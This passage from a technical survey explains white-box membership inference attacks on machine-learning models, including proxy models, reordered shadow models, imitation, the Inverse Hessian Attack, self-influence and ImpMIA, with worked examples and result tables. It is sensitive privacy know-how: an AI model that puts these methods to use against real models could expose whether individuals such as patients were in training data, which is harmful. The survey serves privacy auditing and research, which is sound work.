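### A proxy built on the target's own features

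In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson avoid the reordering problem by training a proxy model that shares hidden layers with the target. The attack looks for features that the target relies on more than it should. In one example, a face-recognition model had been trained on a photo of Tony Blair with an unusual pink background. The model recognised Blair by his face in new photos, but in the training photo it relied on the background. All the predictions were correct, so the outputs alone would not have revealed the difference.

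**The linear case.** Suppose that within each class the features are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance σ² in the training set as in the population. Let μ be a feature's population mean for the class and m its mean in the training set. If half of the tested records are members, a feature with value x contributes

x(m − μ)/σ² + (μ² − m²)/(2σ²)

to the logarithm of the odds that the record is a member. The attacker adds up these contributions over all features. Suppose that blood pressure, rescaled so that σ = 1, has a mean of 0 among all patients with a certain kidney disease but 0.2 among those in the training set. A patient with that disease and a value of 1.5 gets 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, which corresponds to a 57% probability of membership. Ten independent features with the same values would raise it to 94%.

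The attacker knows neither m nor μ, but the target's weights contain information about m. Under the same assumptions, an ideal linear classifier gives each feature a weight of m/σ². A proxy model trained in the same way on population samples gives it a weight of about μ/σ². The attacker can therefore subtract one model's parameters from the other's:

score = s((W − W′) · x + b − b′)

W and b are the target's weights and constant for the record's true class, and W′ and b′ are the proxy's. The function s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts log odds to a probability. In the example, the target's weight is 0.2 and the proxy's is 0, so the formula gives the same 57%.

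On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, this attack achieved on average 84% of the advantage of an ideal attack that knew the true means. Real data rarely satisfy these assumptions, so Leino and Fredrikson also designed a version that replaces the subtraction with a small neural network. The attacker trains this network on shadow models to compare each pair of weights. On the synthetic data, the network learned a function almost identical to subtraction.

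**Deep networks.** For a network with several layers, the attacker repeats the following for each hidden layer:

1. Run the population samples through the target up to that layer and record the activations.
2. Train a proxy for the remaining layers, using these activations as input. The target and the proxy now use the same features, so unit 7 is the same unit in both.
3. For the record in question, approximate the remaining layers of each model by a linear function.
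4. Apply the linear formula to the two approximations, with the activations in place of x.

The approximation in step 3 uses the average slope of the class's score along the straight line from zero to the record's activations. For example, with a single activation z, the function max(0, z − 1) has slope 0 from z = 0 to z = 1 and slope 1 from z = 1 to z = 3, so its average slope is 2/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 2, which is exactly the function's value at z = 3. If the function is not zero at z = 0, the attacker adds its value there as the constant. The last layer is already linear and needs no approximation.

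The attack on each layer produces one probability of membership, and a small network combines these probabilities. To train this network, the attacker trains shadow models on part of the population samples, attacks every layer of each one, and labels the results. Reordering does not affect this step because a probability of membership has the same meaning in every network. However, the step takes a lot of computation because each layer of each shadow model needs its own proxies.

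The combined attack clearly beat the attack on any single layer in all four image networks, so the early layers must also have leaked information. Nasr and colleagues found a different result for AlexNet, where an attack using only the last layer's gradient did almost as well as an attack using everything together.

**Choosing the threshold.** The attacker treats a sample of the population records as non-members and, for each class, sets the threshold at the value that 99% of their scores fall below, which should give an FPR of about 1%. However, the published procedure takes these records from the proxy's training data. A proxy fits its own training records unusually well, which would lower their scores and make the threshold too lenient. Setting the threshold with population records kept out of the proxy's training would avoid this.

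### How well the proxy attack works

Leino and Fredrikson tested the attack on nine real datasets. They trained the target on a quarter of each dataset, used another quarter as non-members and gave the attacker the remaining half. The table gives averages over ten random splits. "Correctness" means labelling a record as a member whenever the target's prediction for it is right, and "outputs" is the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. Precision is the share of records labelled as members that are members.

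| Data | Accuracy: correctness | Accuracy: outputs | Accuracy: proxy, subtraction | Accuracy: proxy, learned comparison | Precision: outputs | Precision: proxy, learned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 52.2% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Diabetes | 51.7% | 50.8% | 51.7% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 56.1% |
| Hepatitis | 59.5% | 55.3% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 52.8% | 60.9% |
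| German credit | 61.8% | 58.2% | 62.3% | 62.2% | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| Adult (income) | 50.6% | 52.4% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| MNIST | 50.6% | 50.6% | 57.5% | 52.1% | 50.6% | 64.0% |
| Faces | 58.2% | 59.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 60.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 76.6% | 79.2% |

The proxy attack was usually the most accurate, but rarely by much. On CIFAR-100, the target classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 31% of the test images, so checking whether it classified an image correctly was enough to identify most members. On MNIST, the target was almost as accurate on new images as on its training images, but subtraction still reached 57.5% accuracy, while both simpler attacks were close to guessing.

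Raising the threshold increased precision. With the 99% threshold, the learned comparison reached at least 75% precision on all four image networks, including the one for MNIST. Half of each test set were members, so a precision of 75% means that the TPR was three times the FPR. If the FPR really was 1%, the attack found only 3% of the members. Precision also depends on how common members are. In the kidney clinic's register, only a quarter of the patients are members, so half of the people the same attack identified as members would be non-members.

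The experiments do not show how much data the attacker needs, because the target's training set and the attacker's data grew together. On synthetic data, the subtraction attack's accuracy fell from 60.5% with 100 training records to 55.0% with 400. Accuracy also fell on the Adult dataset as the data grew from about 6,100 records to 48,800. It probably fell because a larger training set resembles the population more closely, which leaves the attack less to detect.

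Leino and Fredrikson also attacked models trained with differential privacy, at values of ε from 0.25 to 16. They warn that a large ε may protect very little, since at ε = 16 the attack did nearly as well on the breast cancer, diabetes and face data as it did without the defence. The face data are better evidence for this, because the attack barely beat guessing on the breast cancer and diabetes data even without the defence. On the face data, the defence also cut the target model's test accuracy from 84% to 46%.

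At ε = 0.25, where the theoretical limit on attack accuracy is 64.2%, the best attack reached 53.5%. Many of the protected models were useless, however. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they did no better than guessing at any ε. German credit was the only dataset where ε = 16 gave good protection with little loss of model accuracy. Leino and Fredrikson varied only the amount of noise, so more careful tuning might have produced better models. Cretu and colleagues later found that even ε = 50 reduced white-box attacks to an AUC of about 0.50 on two datasets, again with a loss of model accuracy.

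### Putting shadow models back in order

Instead of sharing layers with the target, an attacker can train ordinary shadow models and then reorder their units to match the target's. Cretu and colleagues adapted methods that other researchers had developed for merging networks:

1. Describe each unit in a layer of the target and of the shadow model, either by its weights or by its activations on 500 records.
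2. Find the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, does this without trying every order.
3. Reorder the shadow model's units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it so that the outputs stay the same.
4. Continue with the next layer.

The top-down version starts at the output, where the units are already in the same order in both networks, and compares outgoing weights. In the two-unit example, the outgoing weights are 3 and −1 in network A and −1 and 3 in network B, so matching them reveals the swap. The bottom-up version starts at the input and compares incoming weights.

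The next table gives the AUC on the small CIFAR-10 network. The last column combines activations and gradients from all four layers with the contribution of each last-layer unit to the score of the true class.

| Source of the attack model's training examples | Activations, last hidden layer | Gradients, last layer | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known members of the target | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
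| Shadow models, not reordered | 0.509 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Shadow models with the target's starting weights | 0.750 | 0.822 | 0.862 |
| Reordered, bottom-up weights | 0.581 | 0.795 | 0.855 |
| Reordered, top-down weights | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.856 |
| Reordered, activations | 0.652 | 0.797 | 0.860 |
| Reordered, correlation between activations | 0.639 | 0.795 | 0.863 |

Top-down matching recovered all of the signal in the last hidden layer. But an attack on the shadow models' outputs alone scored 0.815, so the recovered activations were no better than what a black-box attacker already has. The benefit came from combining them with other signals. Reordering affected gradients less to begin with, probably because the attack model could still learn from their size.

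At 1% FPR, reordering raised the TPR of the combined attack from 7.8% to 12.3%, so the attack found over 50% more members. The 4.5% improvement given in the paper's summary is the difference in percentage points. The attack on outputs had a TPR of 7.2%, so without reordering, access to the weights would have added only 0.6 percentage points at this FPR.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. The AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.878 on Texas100, but this gain is smaller than the margins of error, which were 0.03 to 0.05. It rose by less than 0.01 on the other three combinations of model and data. An auditor who has already trained shadow models can try reordering with little extra computation, and it did no clear harm in any experiment.

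Matching worked worst in large layers in the middle of a network. In the CIFAR-10 network's third layer, which has 500 units, the best method reduced the distance between the two networks' weights only from 31.0 to 29.4. The correlation between matched units' activations rose from 0.01 to only 0.20. Some units may have no counterpart in the other network, and a matching mistake in one layer can carry over to the next. A simpler method that sorts units by the sum of their weights had almost no effect. For ResNet, Cretu and colleagues reordered only the features entering the last layer, and they left transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work.

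Reordering may matter most when a developer releases a model without its last layer, because an attacker then has activations but cannot compute the loss or its gradient. Top-down matching cannot be used in that case, since it compares the weights of the missing layer. The remaining methods reached an AUC of at most 0.652 on the small CIFAR-10 network. Matching by activations worked much better on VGG16, a larger network, where it raised the AUC from 0.525 to 0.672.

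Cretu and colleagues also compared their method with the proxy attack. When the attacks used only each unit's contribution to the true class's score, the AUC was 0.805 with reordered shadow models, 0.726 with shadow models in their original order, and 0.708 with the proxy attack. They suggest that a proxy with frozen lower layers memorises its data differently from a network trained in full. The comparison is not quite fair to the proxy attack, because they applied it only to the last layer and could not reproduce its approximation for earlier layers.

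The same contributions are the basis of IA, the attack that did poorly in *LeakBoost*. In Cretu and colleagues' tests with known members, adding these contributions to the last layer's outputs and gradients raised the AUC on all five models, by 0.008 to 0.021.

### Imitating the target with fewer models

The strongest black-box attacks need far more than ten shadow models. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, compares a record's score on the target with its scores on shadow models trained with and without that record. The recommended number of shadow models for LiRA is 256, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites a finding that the attack performs close to guessing with only two. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) proposes saving computation by training many shadow models jointly with shared parts.

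Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduce the number of models instead. Ordinary shadow models are independent of the target and vary a lot, so an attacker has to average over many of them. Du and colleagues train each model to copy the target's behaviour, which reduces the variation. The attack needs only the target's output probabilities:

1. Train a new model on population samples to reproduce the target's log probabilities. Errors on the true class and on the most likely wrong class count more than others, 11 times as much when there are 100 classes. This model imitates how the target treats non-members.
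2. From each class, choose the 100 population samples on which the target has the lowest loss. Continue training a copy of the model on them in the normal way, with their true labels. The copy imitates how the target treats members.
3. Repeat until there are ten such pairs.
4. Score the record in question on the target, using the log probability of the true class minus that of the most likely wrong class. Call this s.
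5. Average the same score for the record over the ten non-member models to get s_out. For s_in, average it over the ten member models, using the chosen samples from the record's class as stand-ins for the record.
6. Compute (s − s_out)² − (s − s_in)². A high value suggests a member.

If s is 6, s_out is 3 and s_in is 7, the result is (6 − 3)² − (6 − 7)² = 9 − 1 = 8. It is positive because s is closer to s_in than to s_out, so the record looks more like a member.

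The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR when the attacker trains all models before seeing the records to be tested. PMIA was the best earlier attack under these conditions. The targets were ResNet-50 networks for the image data and simpler networks for the last two datasets.

| Data | LiRA, 256 models | PMIA, 256 models | Imitation, 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
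| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Purchase100 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Texas100 | 0.2% | 5.7% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the imitation attack took 6.7 hours on one GPU, compared with 143 hours for PMIA. When Du and colleagues replaced imitation with ordinary shadow training and kept the rest of the attack, the TPR fell from 3.4% to 1.5%, so copying the target seems to be what helps. The imitation attack's balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.1%, only slightly higher than the 60.0% for a simple threshold on the loss.

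Du and colleagues highlight a roughly tenfold increase in the TPR on Fashion-MNIST, but they measured it at an FPR of 0.001%. The test had fewer than 12,000 non-members, so a single false positive would exceed that rate. The figure therefore depends on the score of the highest-scoring non-member, so the results at 0.1% are more reliable.

Each imitation model starts from its own random weights, so its hidden units are not in the same order as the target's, even though it is trained to copy the target's outputs. An attacker who wanted to add activations or raw gradients would still have to reorder them.

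### What the attacker still needs

Shadow models can replace a large number of known members. In Cretu and colleagues' test on the small CIFAR-10 network, the attack that used known members had 10,500 of the target's 14,000 training images. The attack that used reordered shadow models did just as well without any of them. On Texas100, the attack with known members did better, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.878 for the one with shadow models.

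The attacker needs many population samples instead. In the main experiments on the proxy attack, reordering and imitation, the attacker had about twice as many samples as the target had training records. For the kidney model, that would mean 20,000 files from other clinics. In two of Cretu and colleagues' five settings, VGG16 and ResNet-18, the attacker's data also contained the target's whole training set, without labels, so those results are weaker evidence about an attacker who has only population samples. The unlabelled attack of Nasr and colleagues needs no shadow models, but it needs a pool that overlaps the training set.

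White-box access reveals the architecture but not necessarily the training recipe, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and any data augmentation. Cretu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the recipe. Otherwise the attacker would have to guess it. Pang and colleagues' attack on Imagen worked much less well when the target had trained for a shorter time. Imitating the target should depend less on the recipe because the target's own outputs guide the training. Du and colleagues found that using the wrong architecture made little difference.

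Leino and Fredrikson suggest that a developer could reduce leakage by training on public data first and fine-tuning only the last layers on private data, since fewer layers would then contain private information. But public starting weights also make it easier for an attacker to train shadow models whose units match the target's.

Which method takes less computation depends on how many models the attacker wants to test. Ordinary shadow models can serve for every target trained with the same recipe on similar data, while imitations work only for the target they copy. At the CIFAR-10 running times, imitation takes less time only for up to about 21 targets. For language models, it matters more whether the attacker has to repeat fine-tuning or pre-training. Shailesh K fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights in six to seven minutes on a single GPU, so an attacker can easily repeat such fine-tuning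 for several shadow models. Almost no one except the companies that train large models can repeat the pre-training of one even once.

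## Attacks that need the rest of the training set or a pool containing it

A shadow model shows roughly how the target would respond to a record it had not trained on. An attacker who has all the other training records can test more precisely whether the target's weights look like the result of training with the record or without it. An attacker who has only a pool of candidates containing the training set can run a less precise version of the same test. Both tests are worthwhile only if the weights hold information about membership that the loss does not, and researchers have disagreed about that since 2019.

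### Does an attacker need more than the loss?

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the loss is enough under a particular assumption about training. Training is partly random, so the same records can produce different weights. They assumed that the probability of ending up with weights w is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of w on the training records) / T)

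where T measures how random the training is. Under this assumption, two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

Adding a record z to the training set adds ℓ(w, z), the loss on z, to the total. This multiplies the probability of w by exp(−ℓ(w, z)/T), apart from a rescaling that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If the attacker knows the other training records and half of the tested records are members, the log odds that z is a member are

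(τ(z) − ℓ(w, z)) / T

The rescaling produces the threshold τ(z), which is roughly the loss on z of a typical model trained on the same records except z. The formula uses the target's weights only to compute the loss, so an attacker who can see the loss gains nothing from seeing the weights.

Suppose T is 0.2 and the kidney model has a loss of 0.1 on a patient. If models trained without this patient typically have a loss of 0.5, the log odds of membership are 2, or a probability of 88%. If they typically have a loss of 0.1, the patient is just easy to predict, and the probability stays at 50%.

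The best attack therefore needs the right threshold τ(z) for each record, and the proof doesn't show that a single loss threshold is the best attack. Nobody can calculate τ(z) exactly for a neural network. Sablayrolles and colleagues estimated it with 30 shadow models for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and reached 77.6% accuracy, barely more than the 77.1% from one threshold for all images.

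They also tried an attack that uses the weights. It trains a second model on separate data and checks whether the target's weights differ from that model's in the direction that training on z would push them. On logistic regression with 400 images, this attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. The result is consistent with the proof, because a single threshold ignores how hard each image is. An outsider with population samples could use this method on a simple linear model, but not on a neural network, because the weights of two separately trained networks are not comparable.

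The proof is most convincing for an attacker who already knows the other training records. Any other attacker has to average over the possible training sets, and the model's weights might help identify which of those sets are likely.

Suri and colleagues object to the assumption itself. The formula describes a training method that adds carefully chosen random noise and gradually reduces its learning rate to zero. In ordinary SGD, the learning rate does not shrink to zero, and the noise comes from the random choice of batches and is larger in directions where the loss curves steeply.

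Suppose that, near a minimum, the loss curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another. Under the 2019 assumption, the weights typically end up ten times as far from the minimum in the flat direction as in the steep one. The formulas that Suri and colleagues use imply that SGD ends up about equally far from it in both directions, if the learning rate is small and there is no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The probability of a set of weights then depends on its distance from the minimum as well as on its loss. To test a record, the attacker has to work out how far the minimum would move if the record were removed, which requires the weights.

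This result assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum and that training has settled into a steady state around it. It also assumes that removing one record leaves the curvature and the lowest achievable loss unchanged, which may be false for an unusual patient. The theory excludes models that reach a training loss of exactly zero. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one. Their theorem shows that the 2019 proof does not settle the matter for SGD, but the size of the white-box advantage has to be measured in experiments.

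*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* still cites the older conclusion as one of two reasons for considering only black-box attacks. The other reason is that attackers often can't get the weights.

### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned their theorem into an attack called the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the distance the weights have to move to cancel it. For a gradient of 2, that distance is 0.2 in a direction with curvature 10 and 2 in a direction with curvature 1.

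Let g be the gradient of the loss on the tested record, and G the sum of the gradients of all the other training records, divided by the number of training records n. Without weight decay, the score is

ℓ(w, z) / (1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂) / η

I₁ = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n

I₂ = 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g)

where η is the learning rate and μ is the momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next. I₁ measures the size of the record's influence on the weights. I₂ measures its alignment with the influence of the other records, and is negative if they pull in opposite directions. Weight decay adds two more terms, which made almost no difference in the experiments.

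A tested record's gradient pointing opposite to the sum of the other records' gradients is a sign of membership, because the gradients of all the training records add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss. The other records' gradients must therefore add up to the negative of a member's gradient. If the tested record is a non-member, the other records are the whole training set, so their gradients add up to zero.

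Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w as the test result for every patient. Its loss on a patient with result a is (w − a)²/2, so the gradient is w − a and the Hessian is 1. The best w is the average of the training values. The attacker wants to know whether a patient whose result is 6 was in the training set. Here η = 0.1 and there is no momentum.

| | The patient is a member | The patient is a non-member |
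|---|---|---|
| Training values | 1, 2, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Trained weight | 3 | 3 |
| Loss on the patient | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| I₁ | 3 | 3 |
| I₂ | −6 | 0 |
| Score | 34.5 | −25.5 |

The two models are identical and have the same loss on the patient, but the scores are far apart. Someone who knew the other records could also get the answer by retraining, which IHA replaces with a calculation. A model trained only on 1 and 2 would have a weight of 1.5 and a loss of 10.1 on this patient, so a loss of 4.5 would suggest that the patient was in the training set.

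### How well the Inverse Hessian Attack works

Suri and colleagues compared IHA with LiRA, which used 127 shadow models for each target. The Purchase-100 targets were small two-layer networks trained on 80,000 records. The MNIST-Odd task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

| Data | AUC, loss | AUC, LiRA | AUC, IHA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, IHA |
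|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

(An appendix gives LiRA's AUC on Purchase-100 as 0.634.) IHA found over seven times as many members as LiRA on Purchase-100, but the image results are much closer, and LiRA did better on MNIST-Odd. The MNIST-Odd result doesn't fit the theory well, because Suri and colleagues chose a linear model and a squared-error loss for that task to satisfy the quadratic assumption.

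They removed terms from the score on a smaller version of Purchase-100. The results fit the one-weight example, where neither the loss nor I₁ distinguishes the two cases:

| Terms used | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ (size of influence) | 0.591 | 0.09% |
| I₂ (alignment) | 0.704 | 0.70% |
| I₁ and I₂ | 0.779 | 16.65% |
| Loss, I₁ and I₂ | 0.791 | 19.00% |

I₂ carries most of the information, but a given value means little without I₁ to show how large the record's influence is.

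IHA has an unfair advantage over LiRA because its user knows every other training record. To check how much of IHA's advantage in accuracy comes from this knowledge, Suri and colleagues ran a black-box attack with the same knowledge, training 100 models without each tested record. Its AUC on the smaller Purchase-100 was 0.737, against 0.791 for IHA. A version of LiRA with leave-one-out models reached 0.633. These comparisons suggest that access to the weights helps, although a better black-box attack might match IHA.

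IHA and LiRA also find different sets of members. In a test on 500 members and 500 non-members, with thresholds set for an FPR of about 5%, each attack found 22% or 23% of the members. Going by the published agreement rates, the two attacks had 42 flagged members in common and no flagged non-members. An auditor who can run both attacks could treat the records that both flag as the most clearly exposed.

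The Hessian limits the attack to small models. The Purchase-100 network has about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. Computing it took 43 minutes, and each record then took 0.16 seconds, so 1,000 records take about 46 minutes in total, compared with over three hours for LiRA. An approximation that never builds the full Hessian gave almost the same accuracy but took 85 seconds per record, or nearly a day for 1,000.

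The inverse is also unstable in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so Suri and colleagues added a constant to the curvature in every direction. The best constant depends on the network. On a larger, four-layer network, the usual value of 0.2 gave a TPR of 0.16% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 9.09% for LiRA. Raising the constant to 0.5 increased the TPR to 12.12%, although LiRA still had the higher AUC (0.843 against 0.768). No established method exists for choosing this constant before an audit.

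### What happens when some of the training set is missing

An attacker is unlikely to have all but one of the training records, so Suri and colleagues also estimated G from random subsets of the training set. This test again used the smaller Purchase-100.

| Share of the other training records known | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
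| 60% | 0.638 | 0.86% |
| 40% | 0.607 | 0.28% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |

When the attacker is missing a tenth of the records, the attack's TPR falls by over three quarters. With a fifth of the records, the attack is no better than a simple threshold on the loss, which had an AUC of 0.589.

The attack is this fragile because G is the small remainder after thousands of gradients cancel. In the one-weight example, an attacker who didn't know about the 4 in the second training set would calculate I₂ as −2 instead of 0, which makes the non-member look more like a member. When thousands of records are missing, these errors are much larger than the contribution of the record being tested.

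IHA therefore suits the developer, or an auditor who receives the complete training set and the training settings from the developer, but it has no practical use for an outsider. Someone who could run it would often not need it, because anyone who holds all the other training records and knows the size of the training set can count the records to find out whether one is missing. An auditor can still use it to measure each patient's exposure without setting aside data for shadow models.

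### Self-influence

Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, had already used the Hessian in an attack that doesn't need the rest of the training set in the same way. They asked how a record's loss would change if training gave that record slightly more weight. The weights would move in the direction −H⁻¹g, so the loss would change at the rate

self-influence = −gᵀH⁻¹g

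A well-fitted member has a gradient near zero, so its self-influence is also near zero. The attack labels a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly and its self-influence lies between two thresholds. The attacker chooses the thresholds using known members and non-members. In the main experiments, the attacker knew half of the training set.

Self-influence is similar to I₁ but contains nothing like I₂. In the one-weight example, it is −9 whether or not the patient is a member. It can reveal membership only when training has made members' gradients smaller than non-members' gradients, and a gradient-norm attack has the same requirement.

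Cohen and Giryes trained networks on 100 to 25,000 images without augmentation. The table gives balanced accuracy for ResNet-18 with 25,000 training images.

| Data | Correctness only | Classifier on outputs | Self-influence | FPR of self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 10.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.7% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 7.2% |

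Self-influence did better with fewer training images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it reached 95.1%, compared with 90.4% for the best other attack. With 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly classified nearly half of the non-members as members, although Cohen and Giryes conclude that it avoids the high false positive rates of earlier attacks.

Augmentation weakens this attack, as it does gradient-norm attacks. An adapted version averages the gradient over random crops and reflections of the image. It reached 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 89.8% on CIFAR-100 against ResNet-18 models trained with augmentation on 25,000 images.

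The adapted version did about as well as Nasr and colleagues' attack model on two of the same published networks, with 75.2% against 75.1% on AlexNet and 74.7% against 74.3% on DenseNet. It needed far less labelled data, since Cohen and Giryes set its two thresholds with 1,000 images of known membership status. It also did better on ResNet (69.4% against 64.3%), but they had to train a new network for that test, and its members were easier to find because it fitted 99% of its training images, compared with 89% for the published network.

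Later tests were less favourable. Suri and colleagues calculated self-influence with the exact Hessian and got the same AUC as an attack using the loss on all three datasets. Golbari and colleagues ranked samples by how close their self-influence is to zero instead of using the two thresholds, which removes the need for known members. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.62, and at an FPR of 0.01% it found 0.01% of the members, which is no better than guessing.

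Self-influence could suit an auditor who has the weights and a few hundred known members, especially if the target model trained on little data. An outsider could rank samples by self-influence on a published model, but probably couldn't confidently identify anyone as a member.

### ImpMIA: rebuilding the weights from the candidates

Golbari and colleagues designed ImpMIA for an attacker who has the model's weights and a pool of candidate records, but no membership labels. It relies on the fact that a fully trained network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients of its training records.

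This is easiest to see for training with weight decay, which minimises the total loss plus (c/2)‖w‖², where c is a small constant. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so

w = −(1/c) × (sum of the loss gradients over the training records)

Instead of the loss gradient, ImpMIA uses the gradient of the margin (the true class's lead over the best wrong class). With two classes, the loss gradient is −(1 − p) times the margin gradient, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Writing mᵢ for the margin gradient of record i, the weights become

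w = Σ λᵢmᵢ, with λᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/c

A similar formula holds without weight decay for certain networks that continue training after they classify every training record correctly. It determines the direction of the weights but not their length. ResNet-18 and similar networks don't satisfy all the conditions of that theory, so experiments are needed to find out whether the attack works on them.

The attacker knows w and can calculate mᵢ for every candidate. Only the coefficients λᵢ are unknown. Suppose a network has the weights (2, 1, 0), and three candidates have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The only solution is

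(2, 1, 0) = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 1)

The first two candidates contribute to the weights and the third has a coefficient of 0, so the third is the least likely to be a member. If the third candidate's gradient were (1, 1, 0), the coefficients (1, 0, 1) would give the same weights, and the attacker couldn't tell which candidates the model was trained on. The coefficients are unique only if there are fewer candidates than weights and no candidate's gradient is a combination of the others.

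A high coefficient is evidence of membership, but a low one is weak evidence against it. When the model classifies a member very confidently, p is close to 1 and the coefficient is close to 0. ImpMIA mainly finds members that lie near the boundary between two classes and that the network had to memorise.

The full attack works like this:

1. Discard the candidates that the model misclassifies, since most members are classified correctly.
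2. Calculate the margin gradient for each remaining image and its mirror image.
3. Divide the weights into blocks of about 150,000. In each block, search for coefficients that make the weighted sum point in the same direction as the weights, with a penalty for negative coefficients.
4. Combine each candidate's coefficients, favouring candidates that score highly in many blocks.
5. Make small adjustments based on the candidate's margin and class.

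Dividing the weights into blocks saves memory and helps remove chance results, because a non-member is unlikely to get a high coefficient in many blocks. But the method loses some of its theoretical support, because with a pool of 250,000 images, a block probably has more unknown coefficients than equations, so the solution is no longer unique.

### How ImpMIA compares with shadow models

Golbari and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on 25,000 images and compared ImpMIA with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. In the standard setting, the attacker knows the training recipe, all the candidates come from the same distribution, and half of them are members. In the other setting, the attacker knows none of this. The pool has 80,000 images, 50,000 of them from a different source, and the attacker trains the shadow models with the wrong recipe. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

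| Data | LiRA, standard setting | ImpMIA, standard setting | LiRA, nothing known | ImpMIA, nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28% | 1.48% | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.26% | 9.66% | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.59% | 3.67% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA clearly outperforms ImpMIA when LiRA's assumptions hold, but does clearly worse when they all fail. In that case, on CIFAR-10, ImpMIA finds about 690 members with at most five false positives, while LiRA finds about 140.

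In the second setting, ImpMIA and LiRA have nearly the same AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.81 and 0.80). Ranking candidates by gradient norm also reaches 0.81, up from 0.61 in the standard setting, but it finds only 0.11% of members at 0.01% FPR. The mixed pool makes the task easier on average because the model is less confident on images from another source. This is probably also why ImpMIA's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.81. An auditor whose candidates all resemble the training data, such as patients of a single clinic, can therefore expect results closer to those in the standard setting.

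The next table shows which parts of the attacker's knowledge LiRA depends on by removing them one at a time. It gives the TPR at 0.01% FPR on CINIC-10. Attack-R, by Ye and colleagues, compares a record's loss on the target model with its losses on shadow models.

| What the attacker doesn't know | LiRA | Attack-R | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 7.59% | 4.62% | 3.67% |
| Training recipe | 5.81% | 1.62% | 3.67% |
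| Which candidates come from another distribution | 3.73% | 3.27% | 3.28% |
| Share of members in the pool | 5.70% | 2.42% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 0.31% | 5.32% |

LiRA still outperformed ImpMIA on this dataset when only one assumption failed. The mixed distribution reduced LiRA's TPR the most, cutting it in half. Golbari and colleagues tested the unknown recipe with a single wrong guess, which used a learning rate ten times too low and a quarter of the passes over the data. A careful attacker might guess better by comparing the shadow models' accuracy with the target's. To test the unknown share of members, they trained the shadow models on 40,000 images, while the target had trained on 25,000.

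ImpMIA appears to improve when the share of members is unknown, partly because the test allows more false positives. The larger pool has 55,000 non-members instead of 25,000, so an FPR of 0.01% allows five instead of two. With no false positives allowed, ImpMIA's TPR fell slightly, from 2.28% to 1.96%.

LiRA also benefits from the pool in these experiments because its shadow models train on random halves of it. A version whose shadow models never train on the candidates did much worse when nothing was known, with an AUC of 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

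### Incomplete pools, cost and who can use ImpMIA

The theory behind ImpMIA assumes that the pool contains every training record, since missing records leave part of the weights unexplained. Golbari and colleagues tested pools containing smaller shares of the training set on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who knows nothing else. They measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, so these figures are not comparable with those at 0.01%.

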